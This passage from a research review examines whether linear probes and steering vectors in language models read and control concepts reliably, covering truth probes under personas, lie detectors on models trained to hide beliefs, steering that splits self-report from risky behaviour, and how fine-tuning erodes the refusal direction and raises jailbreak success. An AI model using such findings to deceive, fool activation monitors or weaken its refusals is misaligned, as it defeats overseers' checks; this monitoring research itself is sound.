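| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
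|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

The last column comes from a control experiment in which the probe and the steering prompt used the same text. In the main test, the probe was applied to a long extract from a review, while the steering prompt contained only its first 24 words and the closing phrase. In the control, the good sentiment probes became poor steering vectors as well. Gemma's probe was compared with a much weaker mean difference, whose effect had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19 when an instruction was removed from the prompt. The 130% therefore doesn't show that the probe became a strong steering vector. Even for Gemma, the best steering vectors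 were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of λ that steered best lay nearer the mean difference than the range that read best did, and in 55 of those the two ranges didn't overlap. The one exception was at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference shifted truthfulness only slightly, and in the wrong direction. The 60 results aren't independent, since they come from three models and two datasets, but the gap appears at almost every depth, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of layer.

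It is less certain which vector steers best. For sentiment, a vector between the two ends beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. But when the texts were matched, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

### Why a good filter can be a poor push

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the first number in an activation combines honesty and answer length, and the second records length alone. Short and long honest answers give (3, 1) and (6, 4), and short and long dishonest answers give (1, 1) and (4, 4). The mean is (4.5, 2.5) for honest answers and (2.5, 2.5) for dishonest ones, so the mean difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) as a unit vector.

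Reading along (1, 0) uses only the first number. The long dishonest answer then scores 4 and the short honest one scores 3, which is the wrong way round. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the length and gives 2 for both honest answers and 0 for both dishonest ones. The formula finds this filter by itself when λ is small:

| Vector | Direction | Honest readings | Dishonest readings | Cosine with mean difference |
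|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ close to 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| λ = τ | (0.89, −0.45) | 2.2, 3.6 | 0.4, 1.8 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 3, 6 | 1, 4 | 1 |

Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the activation of the short dishonest answer, (1, 1), gives (3, 1), the activation of the short honest answer. Adding the filter, (1, −1), instead gives (2, 0). The filter gives this activation a perfect honesty score, because 2 − 0 = 2, but the first number has moved only halfway to 3 and the second now corresponds to an answer of length 0. Because the filter uses the second number to correct for length, adding the filter changes that number too, which does nothing for honesty if later layers respond only to the first.

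Sadeghi and Becker borrow this distinction between a filter and the pattern it detects from brain imaging. They also turned it into a prediction. If the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, then:

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (strength allowed for w / strength allowed for Δμ) × cosine between w and Δμ

In the real models, the vectors at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed them 1.3 to 1.5 times its strength. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 and 1.4 times the strength would have 42% of the mean difference's effect. The formula correctly predicted which vector in the family would steer best in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of most vectors in Gemma and of the sentiment vectors in the other two models, so some components outside the mean difference direction must also affect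 steering.

Reading and steering also require different rules for transferring a vector from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activation spaces on neutral text. A steering vector is added to activations, so the old-to-new map converts it for use in the new model. A probe scores activations, so the new model's activations have to be mapped into the old model's space before the old probe can score them. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted text about the concepts less well than neutral text.

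The split was weaker for a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question. Where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering towards "unknown" increased "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increase was only 2 to 5 points where a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. A probe for this concept steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama. One vector can therefore come close to serving both uses, but a developer would have needed a steering test to find that out for this concept.

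### When a vector reads well but steers badly

The vector that best separated the cases also steered badly in a test with conflicting instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had to follow one of two instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. At layer 12, the best separator was a mean difference adjusted for covariance, similar to the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. Steering with it gave a success score of 0.156, compared with 0.132 without steering, and introduced refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised the score to 0.530. Averaging may have cancelled out features specific to each conflict.

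This agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker found about accurate filters, although here the better steering vector came from probes, and the comparison didn't include the plain mean difference. Switching to the mean difference won't always help, because in some cases no fixed vector seems to work. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that adding a fixed vector didn't correct a model's errors on medical questions, even though the decodable information was connected to how the model did the task. Erasing that information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to that direction.

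Steering may depend on whether a concept lines up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) starts from the last step of a transformer, which turns the final activation into a score for each word. This step is roughly linear. If C stands for it, h for the activation and d for the steering vector, then:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect of steering therefore depends largely on C(d), the word scores the vector would produce by itself. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, a measure of how accessible the concept was to this last step correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering. Steering with mean differences had no effect at layers where the concept was present but not yet aligned with the output. The test measured changes in word probabilities, which favours this explanation. The explanation might not fit a behaviour such as refusal as well, since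 a model can refuse in many different words.

Gangloff made a similar comparison for mathematical concepts and emotions in two reasoning models from DeepSeek. The reading vector was the mean difference, and the writing vector was the direction that most strongly made the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger. For mathematical concepts, the medians were 0.02 and 0.01, about the same as for two unrelated directions. To promote the name of a mathematical concept as much as the writing vector does, the mean difference would need a push 50 to 100 times as strong, and the text would become incoherent long before that.

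Most researchers test steering on sentiment, emotions and personality traits, which affect the whole text and can always be made stronger, so success with these is poor evidence that a vector for a technical concept will also steer a model.

### Different layers, different directions

A developer also has to choose which layer's vector to use, because a concept's direction can change considerably between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, extracted mean differences for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models. For each concept, Henry divided the layers into zones around the points where positive and negative examples were furthest apart, then compared the directions at the start and end of a zone. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.285 over 493 combinations of model and concept, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970.

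Later layers seem to be better for reading a concept, and the end of a zone has no special status. Probes taken just after a zone beat probes from the point of greatest separation in 69% of cases, which could suggest that a direction turns until the concept has formed and then settles, and that a probe should wait for this point. But when Henry's August 2026 revision added a comparison with other layers at a similar depth, the figure fell to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

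A finding by Shone and Dunlap appears to conflict with this. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If a vector's meaning stays fixed, it's not obvious why concept directions should turn.

The two findings are compatible if later layers add to a concept's representation without changing the part already there. Suppose honest and dishonest prompts differ by (1, 0) at layer 10, and later layers add a further difference of (0, 3). The mean difference at layer 20 is then (1, 3), which is more than 70 degrees from the one at layer 10 (a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32). The original (1, 0) is still in the residual stream and still has the same meaning. Such additions would also help explain why Panickssery and colleagues could use a vector from layer 13 at other layers. Henry estimated each layer's direction separately,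 so the low similarities don't show that any single vector moved.

The linear representation hypothesis can hold at every layer even if a concept's direction rotates between layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that steering directions for risk-taking changed with depth while the relations between them stayed much the same. It is therefore better to compute the similarity of two directions within each layer and then average the results. Averaging each direction over the layers first mixes vectors that are almost perpendicular, and can hide a real relation.

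### Relations that a mean difference misses

Some relations between concepts are symmetric, such as how closely two concepts are connected. Others are asymmetric, such as inclusion, since every abelian group is a group but not every group is abelian. Gangloff tested whether mean differences reflect both kinds, using a graph of 97 mathematical structures in which an arrow leads from each structure to any more general one that includes it.

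The vectors reflected how close two structures were, but not which one included the other. In the smaller DeepSeek model, texts about a structure scored 42% as high on a more general structure three steps away as texts about the general structure did, and 26% as high at five steps. If the vectors reflected inclusion, a text about abelian groups would score higher on "group" than a text about groups would on "abelian group". This pattern held for only 54% to 59% of pairs, and the uncertainty ranges included 50%. Simple statistics of the words in the texts captured closeness just as well, so the mean differences may have recorded little more than shared vocabulary.

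The models did represent which objects belong to which structure. One test used near misses, such as the false claim that a certain symmetry group is abelian. A linear probe separated these from true claims with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. The probe's training data included no claims about the structure being tested, so it must have learned something general about whether such claims are true.

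Gangloff then computed the mean difference from different texts and tokens. The ordinary version averages activations over whole texts about a structure. The new version uses questions about whether various objects are examples of the structure, and takes the activations at the object's name. On such questions, it separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary version. The weakness therefore came from the choice of texts and tokens, not from the use of a single direction. On ordinary texts, however, even the improved vector got no more than two of six closely matched cases right.

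In mathematics, researchers can check what a vector has missed because they know the exact relations between the concepts. They don't know such exact relations for honesty or power-seeking. A mean-difference vector for deception might mostly reflect that a text is about deception, and an evaluation that only compared texts about deception with texts about other subjects wouldn't reveal the problem.

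### What would settle the dispute

To settle the argument over Hewitt's experiments, researchers need the definition that Hewitt asked for. One candidate counts a steered activation as natural only if it stays within the range that the model reaches on ordinary text. Researchers could then take several hundred mean differences, try each at several lengths within that range, and add them in pairs. If the effects of almost all of them grew steadily with length and combined as expected on new prompts, developers could rely on linearity within the range, and Hewitt's vectors would show that it can fail outside. If gradient descent could also find a four-task vector inside the range, length would not be a safe measure of intensity even there.

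Sadeghi and Becker's design is well suited to testing whether one vector can serve for both reading and steering, but they tried it on only three concepts. Repeating it on several hundred, with the same texts for reading and steering and the same limit on side effects, would show how often a single vector falls within the best range for both. The concepts should include technical ones such as Gangloff's mathematical concepts, which the mean difference steered only weakly. If most concepts gave a result like the one for "unknown", that would justify using the same vector for both by default.

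Until then, a developer who wants both a monitor and a control should fit them separately. This takes little extra work, because the mean difference and the covariance-adjusted vector can be computed from the same labelled examples. The two can also be combined. In the "unknown" experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the probe to choose which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the extra "I don't know" replies on uncertain errors and cut the share of correct answers lost from 3% to 0.8%. It helped less in the other two models, and choosing questions by the model's uncertainty about its first word sometimes worked just as well.

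When a developer uses one vector for both reading and steering, a higher reading doesn't prove that the steering worked, because adding a vector automatically raises the reading along it, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Having the unsteered model reread the finished text removes this automatic increase, but the reading can still mislead. When Gangloff inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept into a text, the reading for that concept rose by 0.15 standard deviations and a judge model detected the difference. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge model detected no difference.

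## Whether a reading tracks what drives the answer

In Gangloff's experiment, steering raised a reading without visibly changing the text. Even without steering, a truth probe can be accurate while the model's answer depends on something else that usually varies with truth. Researchers who build a lie detector on a truth direction assume that the direction also affects the answer, but they have rarely checked this.

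### Answering as a scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the readings of linear truth probes track what drives a model's answer. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

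The persona does not seem to have produced the answers mainly by changing what the models represented as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised the share of false beliefs endorsed from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at 57%.

Ghosh also probed the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

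A probe can predict a model's answer from part of an activation that the model doesn't use to choose that answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the persona adds (3, 3) to it for every statement a scholar of 1500 would have believed. Later layers use only the second number to choose between "true" and "false". A probe that reads the first number predicts the answer perfectly. Projecting out the first number sets the reading to 0 but doesn't change the answer, because the second number stays the same.

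Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh used only linear probes, so truth may still affect the answers in a form these probes can't read. But the directions Ghosh removed had little effect on the answers, and a linear lie detector would rely on directions like these.

### What this means for lie detection

A lie detector based on a truth probe flags statements that the model asserts but the probe reads as false. If the reading moves towards "true" along with the answer, as it did under Ghosh's persona, the detector may miss the falsehood. This is a mistake only if the model hasn't adopted the belief, and the probe can't show whether it has, because the probe's reading is itself in doubt.

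Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change in the readings. They gave 15 personas, ten of them historical figures, to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and compared false statements that the persona would have believed with false statements that the persona would not have believed. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an ether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both kinds of statement are false, a difference in how their readings change is more likely to come from the persona than from whether the statements are true.

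The persona's own errors read as somewhat truer than the other falsehoods. But fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the average reading of these errors by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the experimenters challenged these claims by saying that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned Llama models defended only 14% of them. In Sturgeon and colleagues' example, the model playing Darwin withdrew its claim about the ether and apologised for speaking so confidently outside its field, while staying in character.

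Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect on Llama, raising its readings by 0.28 for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The model also defended 56% of its false claims on a range of subjects. A detector that assumes a model has one fixed set of beliefs could therefore be roughly right about a model playing Darwin but wrong about a misaligned one.

Both studies found that readings shift towards the persona, but the size of the shift differed. The models and personas also differed, and the scale may matter too. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting alone shifts a probe's scores, so they relied on comparisons between groups of statements rather than absolute readings. They also found that the models were more likely to defend statements with higher readings. The defence rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average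 reading to 27% at one above. This modest correlation is compatible with Ghosh's finding that the truth direction has little influence on the answer.

A good score on a lie-detection test is hard to interpret if nobody knows what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models that write about their hidden beliefs in their reasoning. One model, which believed the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

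Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

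A reading can be useful as an alarm even if what it measures doesn't cause the answer. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that probes trained on a large deception dataset could outperform leading models that monitored only an agent's actions. But the reading has to correlate with the behaviour it is meant to detect wherever the developer uses it, and the drop from prompted to trained lies shows that it may not.

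### What a model reports and what it does

Asking a model about itself takes less work than testing its behaviour, but its answers are useful only if they are connected to what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tests that connection using steering vectors built by nine methods and applied to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

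Some methods used instructions for a particular task, such as flipping as many cards as possible. Others compared activations from situations where the model itself had chosen more or less risk. The rest used either descriptions of risk-takers or broad personality profiles that never mentioned risk.

The experimenters added each vector at the same layers and strength while the model either played a game or filled in a questionnaire. In the games, the model turned over cards or pumped up a balloon, and going further could bring a larger reward but risked a loss. One questionnaire covered general personality, and the other asked about willingness to take risks. For comparison, the experimenters also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average. The table gives the median effects in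 units of that standard deviation.

| Source of the vector | Effect on risks taken | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed the model's self-description in 31 of 40 tests but didn't change its behaviour in any of 40. Raising the steering strength didn't help. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests, but kept only 7% of their effect when the experimenters switched to the other game. These vectors evidently captured how to play one game rather than a general appetite for risk.

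Task instructions seemed to affect both, but their effect on behaviour came largely from a confound in the contrastive prompts. Telling the model to flip as many cards as possible encourages both risk-taking and choosing a large number, so the mean difference contains both. The experimenters built 12 directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and this remaining effect could not be distinguished from that of the random directions at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The test may be slightly too harsh, because players in these games also take more risk by choosing a larger number.

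The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-description, so the experimenters could combine one of each and control behaviour and self-description separately. When both vectors pushed towards risk, or both away from it, self-description and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When the experimenters reversed the self-description vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could make it describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, and an audit based on questionnaires would miss the change.

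For risk-taking, a direction that changes what a model says about itself is poor evidence of what the model will do. The study tested only this trait, and only in single decisions, so self-description and behavior may be more closely linked for other traits.

### A harmfulness detector in a nearly untrained model

The wording of prompts can give a reading high accuracy even before the model has learned what the prompts mean. Maruyama and Pace took mean differences between harmful and harmless requests at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from near the start of pre-training to the final chat model. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, which they divided into seven categories with up to 1,000 training examples each, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. AUROC on held-out requests from the same datasets was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, when the model could hardly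 have had a concept of harm.

This is possible because even random weights give different tokens different activations. If many harmful requests contain "steal" and many harmless ones contain "describe", the mean difference will reflect those words, and so will the scores for new requests. To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test requests without changing their meaning. On the reworded requests, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it rose gradually with training and was high in the final models. This suggests that the later directions capture more than vocabulary.

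Sentence structure can also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In another test, the harmless requests were copies of harmful ones with only the dangerous content replaced, and AUROC near the start of training was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The early scores rose again when the harmless copies were also phrased differently. Rewording only one side of a comparison can therefore replace one shortcut with another.

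The seven categories didn't share a single direction at any stage. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest. A developer who extracts a single direction for harm should therefore test it on each category, since a good average could hide poor performance on privacy. The geometry alone doesn't establish how the model represents these harms, because much the same arrangement was present near the start of training, when vocabulary probably explained most of it.

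### Checks before relying on a direction

Testing a direction on differently worded data is an easy way to find out whether it depends on vocabulary. This test showed that the early harmfulness directions did, even though their scores on familiar wording looked excellent. A developer should reword positive and negative examples in the same way, and also try a different task. The risk study did the latter and found that vectors built from a model's choices in one game barely worked in the other. Rewording probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with Ghosh's truth probes, because their readings did track the answers and better test data could have confirmed the correlation.

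Comparing a direction with random ones shows how much of its effect any direction would produce. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction based on a probe Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models. This worked no better than steering along random directions.

One random comparison isn't enough. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and extracted a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to guessing, but at later checkpoints individual runs could score well or badly by chance. Random directions also wouldn't have exposed the task-instruction confound in the risk study, because the study's vectors did change behaviour more than random ones. Finding it required directions for surface features such as quantity. For a probe, a nearly untrained copy of the model is another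 useful control, because any accuracy on that copy can't come from the model having learned the concept.

Intervening on the directions revealed a problem with the truth probes. The probes predicted well, with correlations of up to 0.94, but removing the directions hardly changed the answers. Developers have to judge the intervention by the outcome that matters to them. In the risk study, vectors built from descriptions of people would have passed a steering test scored by questionnaire, even though they had no clear effect on the risks the models took.

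Removing a direction can also damage the model, and the resulting change in its answers can be mistaken for evidence that the direction drives them. The risk researchers tried removing the 12 shortcut directions from the model's own activations instead of from the steering vectors. Steering then had almost no effect on self-description, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the effect intact. But removing the shortcut directions also changed the model's answers when there was no steering. The result could therefore mean either that the self-descriptions depended on shortcuts or that the removal disrupted the model's ability to answer a questionnaire. A developer who runs this kind of test should check the unsteered answers too.

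## Whether a direction keeps its meaning after training

A direction that passes all of these checks can still fail after further training, because the checks apply only to the model tested. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their trait directions from the original model and used them on every checkpoint, which works only if the directions still represent the same traits after fine-tuning. Training can make a direction stop representing its trait in several ways, and a measure that detects one may miss another.

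### Translation, shrinkage and rotation

In the two-dimensional example, honest answers average (4, 3) and dishonest ones average (1, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). The averages have readings of 4.8 and −0.2 along this direction, and the detector's threshold is midway between them, at 2.3.

A *translation* moves every activation by the same amount. If fine-tuning moves them all by −3 along the honesty direction, the class means become 1.8 and −3.2. They are as far apart as before, but the two honest prompts in the example now score 1.6 and 2.0, below the old threshold, so the detector never classifies an answer as honest. If the direction stood for harm, the detector would never flag any. Moving the threshold to −0.7, halfway between the new means, would fix the detector.

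A *shrinkage* brings the classes closer together. If the difference falls to (1.5, 2) around the same midpoint, the mean readings are 3.55 and 1.05. The threshold is still in the right place, but the detector makes more mistakes, and moving the threshold would not restore the old accuracy. If the readings in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.25, the share of answers on the wrong side of the threshold rises from about 2% to about 16%.

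A *rotation* turns the difference between the class means without changing its length. If the difference becomes (4, −3) around the same midpoint, both class means have a reading of 2.3 along the old direction, so a frozen direction no longer separates them. Along a refitted direction, (0.8, −0.6), the readings are 3.9 and −1.1, which differ by the full 5.

With d₀ for the mean difference before training and d₁ for the one afterwards, two formulas describe most of this:

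cosine drift = 1 − (d₀ · d₁) / (|d₀| |d₁|)

separation ratio = |d₁| / |d₀|

Real fine-tuning can combine all of these changes. The new gap along a frozen direction is the old gap multiplied by the separation ratio and the cosine similarity. With a ratio of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.9, the gap in the example would fall from 5 to 3.6.

Some researchers describe a concept with several directions instead of one. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, compare the subspaces that such directions span before and after training. If the columns of B₀ and B₁ are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new subspaces, then:

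subspace drift = 1 − (sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀB₁) / k

The singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If the old subspace contains the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space and the new one contains the first and third, the cosines are 1 and 0, and the drift is 0.5. With a single direction, the formula reduces to 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine. A complete reversal, from (3, 4) to (−3, −4), therefore gives a drift of 0, even though a frozen direction would then rank honest answers below dishonest ones.

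The table shows what each measure gives in the example.

| Measure | No change | Translation | Shrinkage | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separation ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Subspace drift (one direction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average reading over both classes, frozen direction | 2.3 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gap between classes, frozen direction | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
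| Gap between classes, refitted direction | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Trait-space monitoring uses something close to the fourth row, since it averages readings over a fixed set of prompts. It should detect a translation immediately, but a shrinkage or rotation around the same midpoint could leave its readings unchanged. By contrast, researchers who report only the cosine between refitted directions would miss even a very large translation.

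Other measures of drift also miss some changes. Chopra subtracts the old activations from the new ones token by token, removes the average change, and counts how many directions account for 90% of the remaining variation. Removing the average also removes any shift that is the same for every token. In the example, every activation changes by (−1.8, −2.4), so nothing would be left to analyse.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) avoids this problem by using two measures. The first is the average cosine distance between a model's old and new activations for named entities, and the second is how much those activations move relative to one another. If all the activations shift together, only the first measure rises. The average distance reached about 11% under supervised fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation, which uses the model's own outputs as training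 targets.

### How the refusal direction drifts

Most of the evidence on concept directions concerns refusal, where a single mean-difference direction can largely switch the behaviour on or off. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this direction while training chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The training data combined 6,659 reasoning examples with 10,000 general dialogues, none meant to weaken safety. At several points during ten passes through the data, they refitted the direction at every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

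The direction drifted steadily in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the training loss is highest at the start, which leads to large updates. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen, it was strongest in the middle layers but also considerable in the deep ones.

How much a direction changes also depends on the kind of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares SFT with RLVR using directions for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility and power-seeking. SFT shifted several directions and compressed them, and this compression corresponds to shrinkage in the example. The directions for stereotypes and coordination stayed comparatively stable. RLVR largely preserved both the directions and the separation between classes. A version of SFT with a penalty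 for changing the model's predictions fell between the two.

How much supervised fine-tuning changes refusal behavior depends heavily on the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on the Alpaca instruction dataset weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Datasets for one narrow task mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Compliance also varied with the random seed. Three runs with the same model and data but different seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

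As that paper's title suggests, a direction's meaning can change in a way that geometry alone can't reveal. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests, which a well-behaved chat model refuses, with harmless ones, which it answers. After fine-tuning, the model may answer both kinds of request while the same direction still separates them. The direction would then represent harmfulness rather than refusal.

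### Leaving the region or moving it

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri distinguish two ways fine-tuning could weaken refusal. Activations for harmful requests could leave the region that represents refusal, or the region itself could change. They describe the region as a cone, the set of all weighted sums of a few refusal directions, with no negative weights. To test the first possibility, they freeze the original directions and measure how far activations for harmful requests extend into the subspace they span. To test the second, they refit the directions and compute how far the subspace has drifted.

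Both kinds of change appeared during unconstrained fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. Between the start of training and checkpoint 1,000, the part of the activation inside the original subspace shrank to 68% of its initial length, subspace drift rose from 0 to 0.31, and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. Drift was again fastest early on, rising 0.07 by checkpoint 100 but only 0.06 between checkpoints 700 and 1,000.

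The frozen measure alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a rotation of the region also lowers readings along the old directions. It may not isolate refusal very well either. Before training, the cosine between an activation and its projection onto the subspace was 0.91, so about 83% of the activation's squared length lay within the subspace. That is a surprisingly large share for a handful of directions out of 4,096, given that the activation must also represent the topic and wording of the request, so the subspace probably includes much that is unrelated to refusal.

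After ordinary fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests were also concentrated in fewer of the refusal directions. Each of the four directions accounted for 24% to 26% of the total in the original model, but one accounted for 46% after fine-tuning. Subspace drift can't detect this change, because the four directions could span the same subspace however the activations are distributed among them.

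Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found the largest drift at layer 16 of 32, with less at layers 8 and 24, whereas Du and colleagues found that drift in Llama 3 tended to increase with depth. The two studies used different training methods, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri edited activations at selected layers without changing the weights. Because drift can peak at different layers, a developer who monitors only one layer could miss most of it.

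### Training that preserves the direction

If drift causes the loss of refusal, preventing it should keep the model safe. Du and colleagues tested this with a penalty on any change in the readings along the original refusal direction. With r for that direction, and x₀ and x for the activations at one token before and during training, they add to the ordinary loss:

α × average over examples of Σ |r · x − r · x₀|

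The sum covers every layer and every token of the response. In the two-dimensional example, a move from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) lowers the reading from 2.0 to 1.0 and adds a penalty of α. A move of the same length to (2.8, 0.4) adds no penalty, because the reading stays at 2.0. The model can therefore learn its new task without penalty as long as the changes are at right angles to the refusal direction.

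A mild penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) reduced drift without lowering task performance. A strong penalty (α of 1 or 2) made the models even safer but limited what they learned. Since most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues also tried a strong penalty for the first few passes, followed by ordinary training. In some runs they added 1,000 safety examples, because nearly all the other training text was harmless and the penalty therefore limited drift only on the harmless side.

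The table gives the average success rate of attacks, which included plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. SWAT is a rival method that does not use the refusal direction and shifts more of the learning to parts of the network where training does less damage to safety.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
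| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| SWAT, with safety examples | 24.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |

Task performance with the early penalty and safety examples was within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in all three models. The refitted directions also stayed closer to the originals, especially in the deeper layers. Their closeness is more informative than stable readings would have been, because the penalty acts on readings along the old direction and doesn't directly prevent the direction from rotating.

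Du and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that drift is a key cause of the loss of safety. The penalty does seem to add something to the safety examples, which on their own lowered the attack rate only to 35.3% in Llama 2. But SWAT did almost as well on Llama 3 without acting on the refusal direction, so keeping that direction fixed isn't the only way to preserve refusal. A penalty along an unrelated direction would also limit how much the model changes, and comparing the two penalties would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the refusal direction.

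Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's RefusalGuard applies a similar penalty to the whole refusal subspace. It freezes the model's weights, learns small edits to the activations, and penalises the squared length of the part of each edit inside the subspace. By checkpoint 1,000, subspace drift was 0.11 instead of 0.31, and the attack rate was 12% instead of 41%. The score on the new task fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. A penalty five times as strong kept the attack rate at its original 7% but lowered the score to 0.749.

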